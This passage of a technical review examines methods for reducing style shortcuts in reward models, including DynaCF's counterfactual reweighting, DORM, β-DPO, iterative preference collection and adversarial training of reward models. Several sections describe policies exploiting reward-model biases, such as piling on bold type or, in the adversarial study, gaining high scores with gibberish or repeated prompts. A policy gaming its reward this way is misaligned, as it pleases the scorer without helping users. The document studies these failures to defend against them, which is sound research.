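The finished model may be a poor starting point for the repair, however. Moya and colleagues tried continuing to train that model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties instead of starting again. On reversed hotels, continued training gave higher accuracy than a fresh start with 100 ties (67.3 percent against 55.9), but much lower accuracy with all 2,000 (80.2 against 95.3). With 2,000 ties, continued training made the model more accurate than before but no less sensitive to the irrelevant details. Its average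 squared margin on held-out ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8, compared with 0.5 after a fresh start.

*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also starts with scores from a reward model, but it is a dynamic method because it updates the weights at every training step to lower the loss on a validation set. It targets noisy labels rather than a named spurious feature.

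## Recomputing weights while the reward model trains

Like DORM, DynaCF updates its weights during training, but it targets shortcuts instead of noisy labels. Liu and colleagues, who developed it, reason as follows:

1. A pair does harm only if the reward model relies on the pair's surface features. A long chosen response is harmless if the model still prefers it after someone cuts the padding.
2. A model's reliance on surface features changes during training.
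3. A score calculated once therefore goes out of date, so the weights should follow the current model.

A model's reliance on shortcuts does change, since it picks up many of them during training. But the claim about harm is too strong, because a pair's gradient depends on how its two responses differ. A pair with a longer chosen response raises the model's weight on length even while that weight is still zero. DynaCF adjusts pair weights only after the model has begun to use a shortcut, and by then the model has already trained at full weight on some of the pairs that produced the shortcut.

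### From a surface edit to a weight

Before training, hand-written rules produce up to four altered versions of each chosen response, or six for code. For ordinary prompts, the rules strip headings, bold type and lists, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and cut repetition. They shorten a response only if it is much longer than the rejected one. The rules for maths and code are more conservative and leave equations and working code unchanged.

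Automatic checks then discard any altered response that is empty, identical to the original or too different from it. An altered response must share at least 55 percent of its tokens with the original for ordinary prompts, 75 percent for code and 85 percent for maths. For maths and code, it must also keep every number. If no altered response passes, the pair keeps its full weight.

The 55 percent threshold is lenient enough that a shortened version of the ibuprofen answer could lose its warning about blood thinners and still pass. A good reward model would score that version lower, and DynaCF would then reduce the weight of a useful training pair.

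At each training step, the current reward model scores the original chosen response, its K altered versions and the rejected response. Let m be the original margin and m′ₖ the margin when altered version k replaces the chosen response. The sensitivity of the pair is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|m - m'_k\right| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[m'_k < 0\right]$$

The first term is the average change in the margin. The second is a flip penalty, a constant μ times the share of altered versions that score below the rejected response. The weight is

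$$w = \max(w_{\min},\ 1 - \gamma s)$$

Liu and colleagues set γ to 1 and w_min to 0.1 but give no value for μ. During the first 5 percent of steps, every weight is 1. The loss still compares only the original responses.

The table applies these formulas to four hypothetical pairs, each with one altered version and an assumed μ of 0.5.

| Pair | Chosen response | Margin | Margin after the edit | Sensitivity | Weight |
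|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Longer | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | Longer | 1.5 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| C | Same length, with headings | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D | Shorter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

A static rule that deletes every pair with a longer chosen response would remove B. It would also remove A, even though length hardly affects the model's margin on that pair, and keep C, even though nearly all of its margin comes from the headings.

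One weakness of the formula is that the rejected response's score cancels out of m − m′ₖ, so the margin change depends only on the chosen response. If both responses in pair C had the same headings, the headings would cancel out of the original margin. Removing them from the chosen response alone would still lower the margin by 0.9, and the pair would lose nine-tenths of its weight.

Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the scores. A margin that falls from 8 to 7 keeps seven-eighths of its size but gets a weight of 0.1, while one that falls from 0.3 to 0.1 loses two-thirds of its size and gets a weight of 0.8. Margins tend to grow as a reward model trains, so with a constant γ, the same proportional change lowers the weight more over time. Dividing the change by the size of the original margin would avoid this but make the weights unstable for margins near zero.

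### Results on two models

Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgments. Accuracy is in percent.

| Training | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unweighted | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, unweighted | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
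| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

DynaCF raised Hard accuracy by 8.7 points on the smaller model and 4.6 on the larger one, while Easy accuracy stayed level. With patterning's main set of weights, Easy accuracy fell about as much as Hard accuracy rose. DynaCF also improved accuracy on Normal, where style favours neither answer, so its models seem to have become better at recognising correct answers as well as less reliant on style.

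Much of the style bias remains. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 50 points to 41 on Qwen3-4B and from 41 to 36 on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-4B scores 50.0 percent on Hard, no better than guessing, although Sun and colleagues note that many reward models score near chance on that split.

The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and one of its experiments suggests that the scores vary by chance. Qwen3-4B trained with only the rules for ordinary prompts scored 84.9 percent on RM-Bench's safety prompts. Adding the maths and code rules raised this to 88.7 percent, although DynaCF doesn't apply those rules to safety examples. The same change raised maths accuracy by only 1.3 points and code accuracy by 0.6. Better weights on maths and code may have improved safety accuracy indirectly, but chance variation of a few points is at least as likely an explanation. The 8.7-point gain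 on Hard is probably too large to be chance alone, but the 0.1-point gain on RewardBench 2 is negligible.

Liu and colleagues also varied the settings on Qwen3-4B. Overall RM-Bench accuracy was 72.0 percent with no warm-up, 73.1 with the standard 5 percent and 72.4 with 10 percent. All three beat the 69.0 percent of unweighted training, so the method doesn't depend on the warm-up. Raising the minimum weight helped at first and then hurt, which suggests that sensitive pairs still contain some useful information. An intermediate γ worked best.

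Training on the altered responses lowered overall accuracy. When a second loss term rewarded the model for scoring each altered response above the rejected one, accuracy fell from 73.1 to 72.6 percent with a coefficient of 0.1, and to 71.8 percent with 0.3. This isn't evidence against training on ties, because the extra term doesn't teach the model to score the original and altered responses equally. The paper doesn't test ties, though doing so would be easy because DynaCF already produces both texts.

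### Stale scores and early scores

The main evidence for updating the weights is an experiment that varied only how often DynaCF recalculated its scores. The last column is the difference between Easy and Hard, a rough measure of style bias.

| Scores calculated | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (unweighted) | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
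| Once, before training | 88.7 | 72.1 | 38.5 | 66.4 | 50.2 |
| Once, after the warm-up | 90.0 | 73.2 | 40.2 | 67.7 | 49.8 |
| Every 20% of training | 90.6 | 75.2 | 44.1 | 70.6 | 46.5 |
| Every 10% of training | 90.8 | 76.1 | 46.3 | 71.8 | 44.5 |
| Every 5% of training | 91.0 | 77.2 | 48.4 | 72.6 | 42.6 |
| At every step | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 41.1 |

Weighting pairs by scores computed before training gave worse results than using no weights, and each increase in how often the scores were recomputed improved the results. Liu and colleagues conclude that out-of-date scores do harm because they suppress reliable pairs and miss pairs that cause problems later.

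The last column suggests a simpler explanation for the harm, that weights based on scores from before training are close to random. A reward model's scoring layer usually starts from random values, so its first scores contain little information about any pair. Using these scores lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.8 points on all three splits and left the style gap almost unchanged. Random weights would probably have the same effect, since they would discard some of the training signal without acting on the shortcut. Training with DynaCF's final weights shuffled among the pairs would test this, but the paper reports no such control.

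(The overall scores in the three rows with periodic updates are 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than the average of their own splits. In the other rows the two agree to within rounding, so small differences in this table deserve little trust.)

The experiment also doesn't test any fixed rule about the text, because all its scores come from a reward model. Liu and colleagues didn't train a model on a filtered, balanced or augmented version of HelpSteer3. Their results therefore don't establish that developers should "move beyond static filtering or augmentation", though that may be right. A model trained on a length-balanced HelpSteer3 might do better or worse than one trained with DynaCF.

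Both fixed scores were measured in the first 5 percent of training, so the table doesn't show how a single late measurement would perform. It might work well, because Patterning, by Wang and colleagues, and the tie selection of Moya and colleagues both succeeded with scores taken once from a fully trained model. The margin of a tie is also the same quantity as DynaCF's margin change.

The clearest example is the tie experiment with a small neural network on artificial features, which Moya and colleagues repeated with five random seeds. They measured the network's reliance on spurious features by its average squared margin on held-out ties, which was 2.77 after training without ties. Adding 500 random ties lowered it to 1.49 (95 percent interval 1.16 to 1.82), and adding the 500 ties with the largest margins lowered it to 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98). The late score was therefore informative, although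 Moya and colleagues used it to add ties, whereas DynaCF uses it to reduce the weight of existing pairs.

Frequent updates may still matter in themselves. With an update every 20 percent of training, the average pair gets a score from about 43 percent of the way through the run. With updates at every step, the average is about 52 percent. These averages are close, yet Hard accuracy differs by 5.9 points. If that difference is real, the age of a score matters as well as the maturity of the model that produced it.

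A small calculation shows how both could matter. Suppose responses differ only in length, always by one unit, and the longer one wins 60 percent of the time. Let w_L be the model's weight on length. Unweighted training converges to σ(w_L) = 0.6, so w_L ≈ 0.41. Now apply DynaCF's formula with γ = 1. If the longer response won, cutting it to the other's length removes the whole margin, so the sensitivity equals w_L. If the shorter response won, the rules don't shorten it, and the pair keeps a weight of 1.

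| Time of scoring | Weight of pairs that the longer response won | Final weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.41 |
| Once, after a full training run | 0.59 | −0.11 |
| Continuously | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The reward model has no preference for length before training, so scoring with it then has no effect. A single score taken late in training measures the bias at full strength, and the correction stays at that strength while the new model trains, which produces a slight preference for short responses. Setting γ to 0.82 would remove the bias exactly, but finding that value would take trial and error.

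Continuous scoring corrects less as the bias shrinks, so it doesn't overshoot, but it also can't remove the bias completely. If the model's weight on length reached zero, every pair would return to full weight, and the 60 percent imbalance would teach the model to prefer length again. A γ of 5 would lower the final weight on length to 0.06, but on real data it would also give many more pairs the minimum weight. The large style gap that remained after DynaCF is consistent with this limit, though it could have other causes.

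Real training differs from this calculation because Liu and colleagues made only one pass through the data. Each pair therefore received a single weight, calculated just before the model trained on it, and the weights for early pairs came from a model with little training. The most useful missing comparison would be to train a model without weights to the end, score every pair with it, and train a new model with fixed weights based on those scores, at several values of γ. This would require at least one extra training run, whereas DynaCF adds about 12 percent overhead to a single run.

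### Other methods that adjust during training

Filtering by the current model's margins predates DynaCF. Wu and colleagues used it in β-DPO in 2024. Their method keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the policy's implicit margins and gives each pair in a batch a sampling weight of exp(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations between the pair's margin and the mean. It then randomly draws 80 percent of the batch using these weights. A pair two standard deviations from the mean has about one-seventh the weight of a pair at the mean, so the method is more likely to discard extreme pairs.

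On the HH-RLHF dialogues, Wu and colleagues tested the filter without the changes to β. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. The filter raised the win rate from 26.2 to 29.0 percent for a model with 410 million parameters and from 51.5 to 53.4 percent for one with 2.8 billion. The full method reached 30.2 and 57.1 percent.

Le and colleagues later compared full β-DPO with ordinary DPO by training three small models on each of two datasets. β-DPO had a higher win rate in five of the six cases, by 0.1 to 1.7 points, but lower accuracy on held-out preference labels in five of the six, by 1.2 to 4.7 points. All of the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a margin of error of about 6 points for each figure, so neither set of differences is strong evidence.

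Wu and colleagues also found that adjusting training pair by pair can hurt performance. They mixed ordinary pairs with pairs whose rejected response came from a small model and was easy to beat. When these easy pairs made up 40 percent of the data, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 29.2 percent. Setting β separately for each pair, according to its current margin, lowered the win rate to 16.8 percent, while using one β per batch raised it to 34.9 percent. The separate values also spread the margins further apart, which would make the next adjustments more extreme. DynaCF also adjusts each pair separately, but it keeps its weights between 0.1 and 1, which limits this kind of feedback.

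Ru, Huang and Zhang argue in *RMO* that DPO often produces a poor distribution of margins, which weakens the training signal. Their method reshapes that distribution. Like β-DPO, it targets the margins and not any particular spurious feature.

Sun and colleagues also call ALBM's treatment of length dynamic, but it adapts to the prompt and doesn't reweight the training pairs.

DORM does reweight the data. Zhang and colleagues first run a reward model several times on each training example with different neurons switched off at random. The variance of its predictions gives an uncertainty u. The distance between the label and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions, gives a disagreement q. The starting weight is

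$$w^0 = e^{\,u - \gamma q}$$

DORM's γ sets how strongly disagreement affects the weights. An example gains weight when the model is uncertain about it and loses weight when the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label. DORM then trains two copies of the reward model, one on the training set alone and one on both the training and validation sets. An example loses weight if the copy that also trains on the validation set fits it worse than the other copy does. A penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values.

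A 12-billion-parameter DORM model trained on 50,000 examples scored 90.5 percent on RewardBench, compared with 86.4 percent for a standard reward model. It was more accurate on Chat Hard (83.4 percent against 74.5) but less accurate on Chat (95.6 percent against 98.3). These scores measure general accuracy, and DORM's effect on a shortcut would depend on the validation set. If long answers also win too often in that set, DORM can give more weight to examples that teach the model to prefer length. With a validation set that lacks this imbalance, DORM could reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut.

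### Mislabelled pairs, hard pairs and shortcuts

A model's scores alone often can't show what is wrong with a pair, and researchers disagree about whether to keep pairs with large margins. β-DPO tends to drop them because the policy has little left to learn from them. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend keeping them. Their theory predicts that pairs with larger and more consistent reward differences bring the measured loss closer to its expected value, and they report more accurate reward models after selecting such pairs.

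The next table applies β-DPO's filter and DynaCF's weights to the same hypothetical margins from a model that favours long responses. The running mean and standard deviation are both 1, μ is again 0.5, and each pair has one valid altered version.

| Pair | Margin | Margin after the edit | β-DPO sampling weight | DynaCF weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer beats a wrong one | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 1 |
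| Padded answer beats an equally accurate one | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| Slightly better answer beats a close rival | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Short accurate answer beats a long one | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer beats a right one (labels swapped) | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.14 | 0.5 |

DynaCF distinguishes the accurate answer from the padded one, although both have a margin of 3.0. A rule that uses only the margin must treat them the same. This is the strongest argument for scoring altered responses, and it applies whether a method scores them once or at every step.

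DynaCF can't distinguish the pair with the short accurate answer, which could correct the model's preference for length, from the pair with swapped labels. In both, the model scores the chosen response below the rejected one, and the edit doesn't change the margin. Both pairs lose half their weight because the flip penalty applies whenever the edited response scores below the rejected one, even if the original did too. The pair with the slightly better answer loses even more weight, although the edit barely changes its margin.

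Applying the penalty only when the edit changes the winner would help, because the short accurate answer would then keep its full weight. The pair with swapped labels would also keep its full weight, though, which would make the formula worse on noisy data. The slightly better answer would still have a weight of 0.3, because a tiny edit is enough to reverse such a small margin.

DORM's starting weights carry a similar risk. A model that strongly favours length will confidently disagree with a label that prefers the short, accurate answer. With γ = 1, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a disagreement of 2, this correctly labelled pair gets a weight of 0.15, the same as a mislabelled pair with those values. Training on the validation set can raise the weight later, but only if that set contains enough pairs in which the shorter answer is correctly preferred.

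Wu and colleagues have some evidence that noise is the larger problem in HH-RLHF. They ranked the pairs in each batch by gradient and compared three filters that each removed a fifth of the pairs. Removing the pairs with the largest gradients, which are the ones the policy ranks most wrongly, gave the highest win rate. They attribute this to swapped labels. That is plausible for this dataset, but the filter would also remove pairs that contradict a shortcut, and win rates from a GPT-4 judge biased toward longer responses might not show the effect of losing those pairs.

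A developer needs information from outside the model, such as a second human judgment, to tell a mislabelled pair from one that contradicts a shortcut. To reduce the number of checks, the developer could review only pairs with clearly negative margins that barely change after surface edits. The developer could then return correctly labelled pairs to full weight and correct any swapped labels.

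## Collecting new preference pairs as the policy changes

DynaCF, β-DPO and DORM adjust the weights of existing pairs. During training, however, the policy moves towards responses the reward model scores highly, including some unlike any in the original pairs. A correlation that did little harm in the old data can then become the easiest one for the policy to exploit.

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.1 points for each bold phrase. If the two responses in an original pair rarely differ by more than three bold phrases, bold type usually shifts the margin by at most 0.3 points and seldom decides a comparison. But a policy can write 40 bold phrases and earn 4 points from them, twice the reward for a correct answer. The original pairs contain no direct evidence about such responses.

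Developers can supply that evidence by updating the dataset with responses from the current policy. How well this dynamic method works depends on who or what labels the new pairs.

### Fresh responses with an unchanged reward model

Zhang and colleagues tested collecting new responses while keeping the same labeller. They used a reward model whose training data included added pairs favouring bold type (0.7 percent) and lists (1.4 percent). The starting policy was a Llama 3 8B model that rarely used bold type.

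For offline DPO, they sampled responses to 60,000 prompts from the starting policy, labelled them with the reward model and trained the policy once. For iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three sets of 20,000 and sampled responses to each set from the latest policy. They also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples and scores new responses throughout training.

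| Policy | Responses with bold type (%) | Responses with lists (%) | Length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 |

Both online methods increased the use of bold type far more than offline DPO did, although PPO used only slightly more lists. After one iteration on 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy was already about as biased as the offline policy trained on all 60,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods exploit a reward model's biases more efficiently because they keep exploring and adapting to new data.

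Part of the effect may have a simpler cause. They also replaced the reference model, π_ref, with the latest policy at each iteration. Rearranging the DPO reward formula gives the policy that training aims for:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If bold type earns a fixed reward bonus δ and the reference model is updated every round, each round multiplies the odds of bold type by e^(δ/β). With a factor of 5, a policy that starts with bold type in 1 percent of its responses reaches 4.8 percent after one round, 20 percent after two and 56 percent after three. With the original reference model and the same reward, the target would stay at 4.8 percent however many rounds followed. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of a weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model. The amplification still matters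 because other researchers also update the reference model this way.

The iterative policy's win rate rose after every round, from 20.7 to 28.3 to 33.1 percent. A developer tracking only the win rate would not have noticed the formatting problem.

### Updating the reward model as well

A fuller version of the loop also corrects the reward model:

1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Find pairs on which the reward model is uncertain or wrong.
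3. Label those pairs.
4. Retrain the reward model and continue training the policy.

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tested a version that uses dynamic selection from a fixed pool instead of collecting new labels. They paused training, generated a response to each prompt in an existing preference dataset, and used a model of writing style to find the old pairs closest to the policy's responses. They fine-tuned the reward model on 2,000 of these pairs, ran PPO and repeated the process once.

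The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting policy to one trained with ordinary PPO. The baselines used 2,000 or 75,000 random records.

| Old pairs selected | 2,000 records, round 1 | 2,000 records, round 2 | 75,000 records, round 1 | 75,000 records, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses resemble the policy's | 54 | 55 | 38 | 41 |
| Half by chosen response, half by rejected | 50 | 53 | 36 | 55 |
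| Rejected response resembles the policy's | 53 | 57 | 37 | 55 |
| Chosen response resembles the policy's | 56 | 59 | 40 | 41 |

Every variant improved in the second round, but each had trained on 4,000 records by then, so the extra training may explain the gain over the smaller baseline. The selection rules also ranked differently against the two baselines. Selecting by the chosen response did best against the small one but clearly lost to the large one. The policy was GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, and larger policies may behave differently.

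Between rounds, 51 to 71 percent of the selected prompts stayed the same. This turnover suggests that the most relevant pairs shift as the policy does, although random sampling of responses would also cause some of it. If the policy adopts a style that no old pair contains, this method can only retrieve the nearest existing pairs.

Active learning collects new labels for carefully chosen pairs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studied it in small grid worlds. In some of the tasks, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Most recordings show the agent walking to the goal and stopping there, so a reward model could learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal.

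Both explanations fit those recordings, but they imply different judgments of one in which the agent stops somewhere else. Chen and colleagues' method keeps a probability distribution over the reward model's weights and selects the recording whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about those weights. A person compares this recording with ones already ranked until its place is clear, which gives a preference between it and every other recording in the ranking.

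The method had a higher average return than standard training on all six tasks. In a task with lava to avoid, the return rose from 8.7 to 17.7. Chen and colleagues ran only five seeds and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. A simpler method that chose individual pairs by information gain did worse than standard training on four of the six tasks, so targeting uncertainty alone is not always enough. The full method may also be sensitive to labelling noise, since one wrong comparison can misplace a recording relative to many others. Because it selects from existing recordings, it can help only if some of them break the spurious pattern.

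### Training a policy to find the errors

A reward model can be confidently wrong, so developers may need to search for its errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate language model to write responses that fool the reward model. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ the score from another reward model, and T the average R₁ score of the starting policy's responses to the prompt. The attacking model receives the reward

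$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant C keeps the second case below the first, and λ is between 8 and 12. The attacker therefore does best with responses that R₁ scores above average and R₂ scores very low.

The attacks exposed different flaws in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. People judged 79 to 100 percent of the attacks successful, depending on the reward model.

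Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of these responses with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary response as chosen, and added the pairs to the original data. They retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the final reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional reward model, and for longer than those trained against one that used RRM's shuffled responses. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on pairs that resemble one another.

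In a simulation with a known quality score, disagreement between reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with quality on adversarial responses, but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. Disagreement is therefore better suited to finding failures than to ranking ordinary responses.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a compatible result from combining adversarial training methods. Llama policies trained against the more robust reward models drifted less from their starting point than policies trained against the ordinary reward model, and a language-model judge preferred their responses. Less drift alone could mean that a policy had learned less, so the judge's preference is important, though the judge may be biased.

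### Which steps of Skywork-Reward-V2 use the current model

The largest example of repeated curation starts from public datasets instead of a current policy. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and selected 26 million for training. Wang and colleagues call this kind of curation the industry's usual remedy for style bias.

The work had two stages. Stage 1 ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs, and Stage 2 processed the rest automatically.

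| Step | Reward model used | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, evaluation | Current | Which human-verified pairs cause errors or low confidence |
| Stage 1, retrieval | Current | How many similar unverified pairs to fetch |
| Stage 1, labelling | None | People and language models supply the labels |
| Stage 2, screening | Best from Stage 1, frozen | Which pairs language models must judge again |
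| Stage 2, filtering | The frozen model and one trained only on human-verified pairs | Which original labels to accept |

In Stage 1, the current reward model guides the search for pairs but doesn't label them. If it gives the correct answer in a verified pair a probability of 0.5 or less, the system fetches up to eight similar pairs. At a probability of 0.6 it fetches up to four, and at 0.95 only one. Similarity depends on the prompt and a description of what a good answer needs, not on the responses, so the search finds difficult kinds of question more directly than it finds formatting shortcuts.

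A model repairs the dataset once, and any later reward model trains on the finished version. The same is true of Bukharin and colleagues' data, since their final reward model also trains from scratch on a fixed set. Both datasets can go out of date once a new policy writes different responses.

A Llama 3.1 8B reward model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 97.0 percent on RM-Bench Easy and 86.5 on Hard. An earlier Skywork model on the same base had scored 49.3 on Hard. A Qwen3-8B model trained on the new pairs scored 91.9 on Easy and 70.1 on Hard, so considerable style bias can remain. The experiments on individual curation steps report only averages across benchmarks, so the source of the Hard gain is unclear. They do show that more data alone was not enough, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs in an earlier version of the project did not improve on the initial model.

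### When the labeller has the same bias

The main objection to collecting new pairs is that a biased judge will also mislabel the new ones. The problem can grow as the policy changes. If a share b of responses contains bold type, and the two responses in a pair are independent, they differ in bold type with probability 2b(1 − b). At the starting share in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, that is under 1 percent of pairs. At the share after iterative DPO, it is 39 percent, so a judge who favours bold type has far more opportunities to reward it. (Responses to the same prompt tend to share a format, so the real figures would be lower.)

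Zhang and colleagues' results support the objection, because one biased reward model labelled every new response. Deleting all the formatted pairs from its training data also did not prevent amplification in their offline experiment. Using a stronger model as the judge may not help. In their matched-pair tests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 80 percent of pairs and the plain version in only 1 percent, and rated the rest as ties.

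People can catch errors that language-model judges miss. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked a 70-billion-parameter reward model, people judged 83 percent of the attacks successful, but Llama 405B agreed in only 24 percent of its test cases. In a Skywork experiment on one round of curation, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points.

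Fresh human labels are not enough on their own, however. When Skywork's annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. That gain may be chance, because the three sets of pairs in this comparison already differed by up to 0.6 points. Giving annotators a description of what the answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points. The full protocol, which also required them to check facts with a search engine and have code run, raised it to 3.2 points.

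This is the best evidence for verifying answers, since most of the gain came after annotators had to check the content. But checking with a search engine can't settle subjective comparisons, such as which of two poems is better, and Liu and colleagues classed about a quarter of their pairs as subjective. Correct labels can also preserve a spurious correlation. If the policy's more accurate answers are also longer, leakage can still give length some weight.

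Human-verified examples can make automatic labelling more reliable. On Skywork's verified pairs, language models alone matched the human labels 75 percent of the time for objective questions and 63 percent for subjective ones. With human curation and similar verified examples in the prompt, agreement rose to 93 and 84 percent. People without language-model tools matched the labels 81 and 76 percent of the time. The comparison favours the assisted models because the original annotators had used such tools under much the same guidelines. Agreement also doesn't rule out a bias shared by the models and the annotators.

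Adversarial pairs don't need a judge, because their labels come from how developers construct them, but the search for them still depends on two reward models. Suppose both models give 1 extra point for bold type and λ is 10. Adding bold type then changes the attacker's reward by 1 − 10 = −9, so the attacker learns to avoid bold type even though both models overrate it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss flaws that all the reward models share. However, they saw little exploitation of length in their simulation, so the added pairs may have some indirect effect on shared biases.

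Counterfactual checks can detect a shared bias without comparing one judge with another. Zhang and colleagues applied their check to OffsetBias, a reward model that other researchers had fine-tuned from FsfairX to remove several biases. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5 to 77.5 percent, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent. A developer could run the same test on the judge before each round of collection and on the reward model afterwards. The judge could also compare each new pair again with the formatting removed, and a person could review any pair whose winner changes. Zhang and colleagues did not test checks during collection, and a fixed set of test pairs can miss failures that appear only in the policy's new responses.

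## What each approach covers and what it costs

A method's coverage is the share of the harmful correlations in a preference dataset that it can act on. A correlation is harmful if a reward model would learn it and a policy could then score higher without improving its answers. Suppose a dataset has five such correlations because its judges favour long answers, bold type, restatements of the question, closing offers of help, and lists, but only in long answers. A rule that balances length covers only the first, however well it works.

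Calculating coverage requires a complete list of a dataset's harmful correlations, so researchers can do it only where they planted the correlations themselves, and never for a real dataset. In the hotel task, Moya and colleagues knew the seven irrelevant details and could vary all of them in the ties, so coverage was complete. The accuracy gains on that task therefore measure how well ties work on known features, but not how well anyone could find unknown ones.

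### Features named in advance

Filters, length balancing, edited ties and DynaCF all start from a list of features, although DynaCF updates its pair weights at every step. Liu and colleagues' edits cover formatting, length, tone and repetition, and, in code, obvious comments and unsupported efficiency claims, but none of them removes emoji. If the reward model learned to favour emoji, each altered response would keep the emoji of the original, so the margin would not change and the pair would keep its full weight. Rescoring tracks how strongly the model relies on listed features, but it can't detect reliance on unlisted ones.

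Patterning uses a benchmark instead of the list. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, so its splits can capture only those biases. Wang and colleagues suggest that other contrasts could serve as targets, such as more and less sycophantic answers (ones that flatter or agree with the user). Their weights picked out some useful data that nobody had flagged. The fifteen-target version gave above-average weight to pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset that other researchers had built to counter style bias.

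### Why rare features matter

Zhang and colleagues found strong evidence that a feature missing from the list can matter even if it is rare, by adding a few formatted pairs to data stripped of bold type and lists. The table includes their results for other amounts of formatted pairs.

| Added pairs (share of the data) | Prefers bold (%) | Prefers lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.35% bold | 66.0 | – |
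| 0.7% bold | 88.0 | – |
| 0.35% lists | – | 74.0 |
| 0.7% lists | – | 77.5 |
| 1.4% lists | – | 79.5 |
| 0.7% bold and 1.4% lists | 83.0 | 80.0 |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 percent is no more than about 500. A person who read 200 random pairs would expect to see one or two of them, and would see none about a quarter of the time. Once someone thinks to look for lists, a text search finds every one, so rarity is mainly a problem for features that nobody has thought of.

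The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the rest of the training set contained no lists and so nothing in it counteracted the added pairs. In ordinary UltraFeedback data, where about 31 percent of responses contain lists, the same few hundred pairs would probably have much less effect. The result applies best to features about which the other pairs provide almost no evidence.

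### Searching for features nobody named

RRM's shuffled responses act on unnamed features without identifying them. Another approach is to identify them first. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to explain a reward model's scores in sentences such as "restates the original equation before solving it". The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller model learns to imitate them.
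2. The smaller model proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs.
3. Another language model tests each explanation with two edits. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score.
4. The smaller model trains with DPO to prefer explanations that passed both tests.

With FsfairX as the reward model and Qwen3-4B as the explainer, the last step raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32.3 to 48.4 percent. GPT-4o alone reached 35.6 percent. About half the explanations still failed after training. Passing is also only modest evidence, because a change of any size in the right direction counts. If the scores moved at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass.

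The edits can change more than the feature they are meant to test. One explanation was that the reward model favours answers that begin with a direct reply. To test this, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer to "Why can cattle fly?" that had suggested cattle have wings. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The new sentence made the answer both more direct and more accurate, so the test doesn't show which change raised the score.

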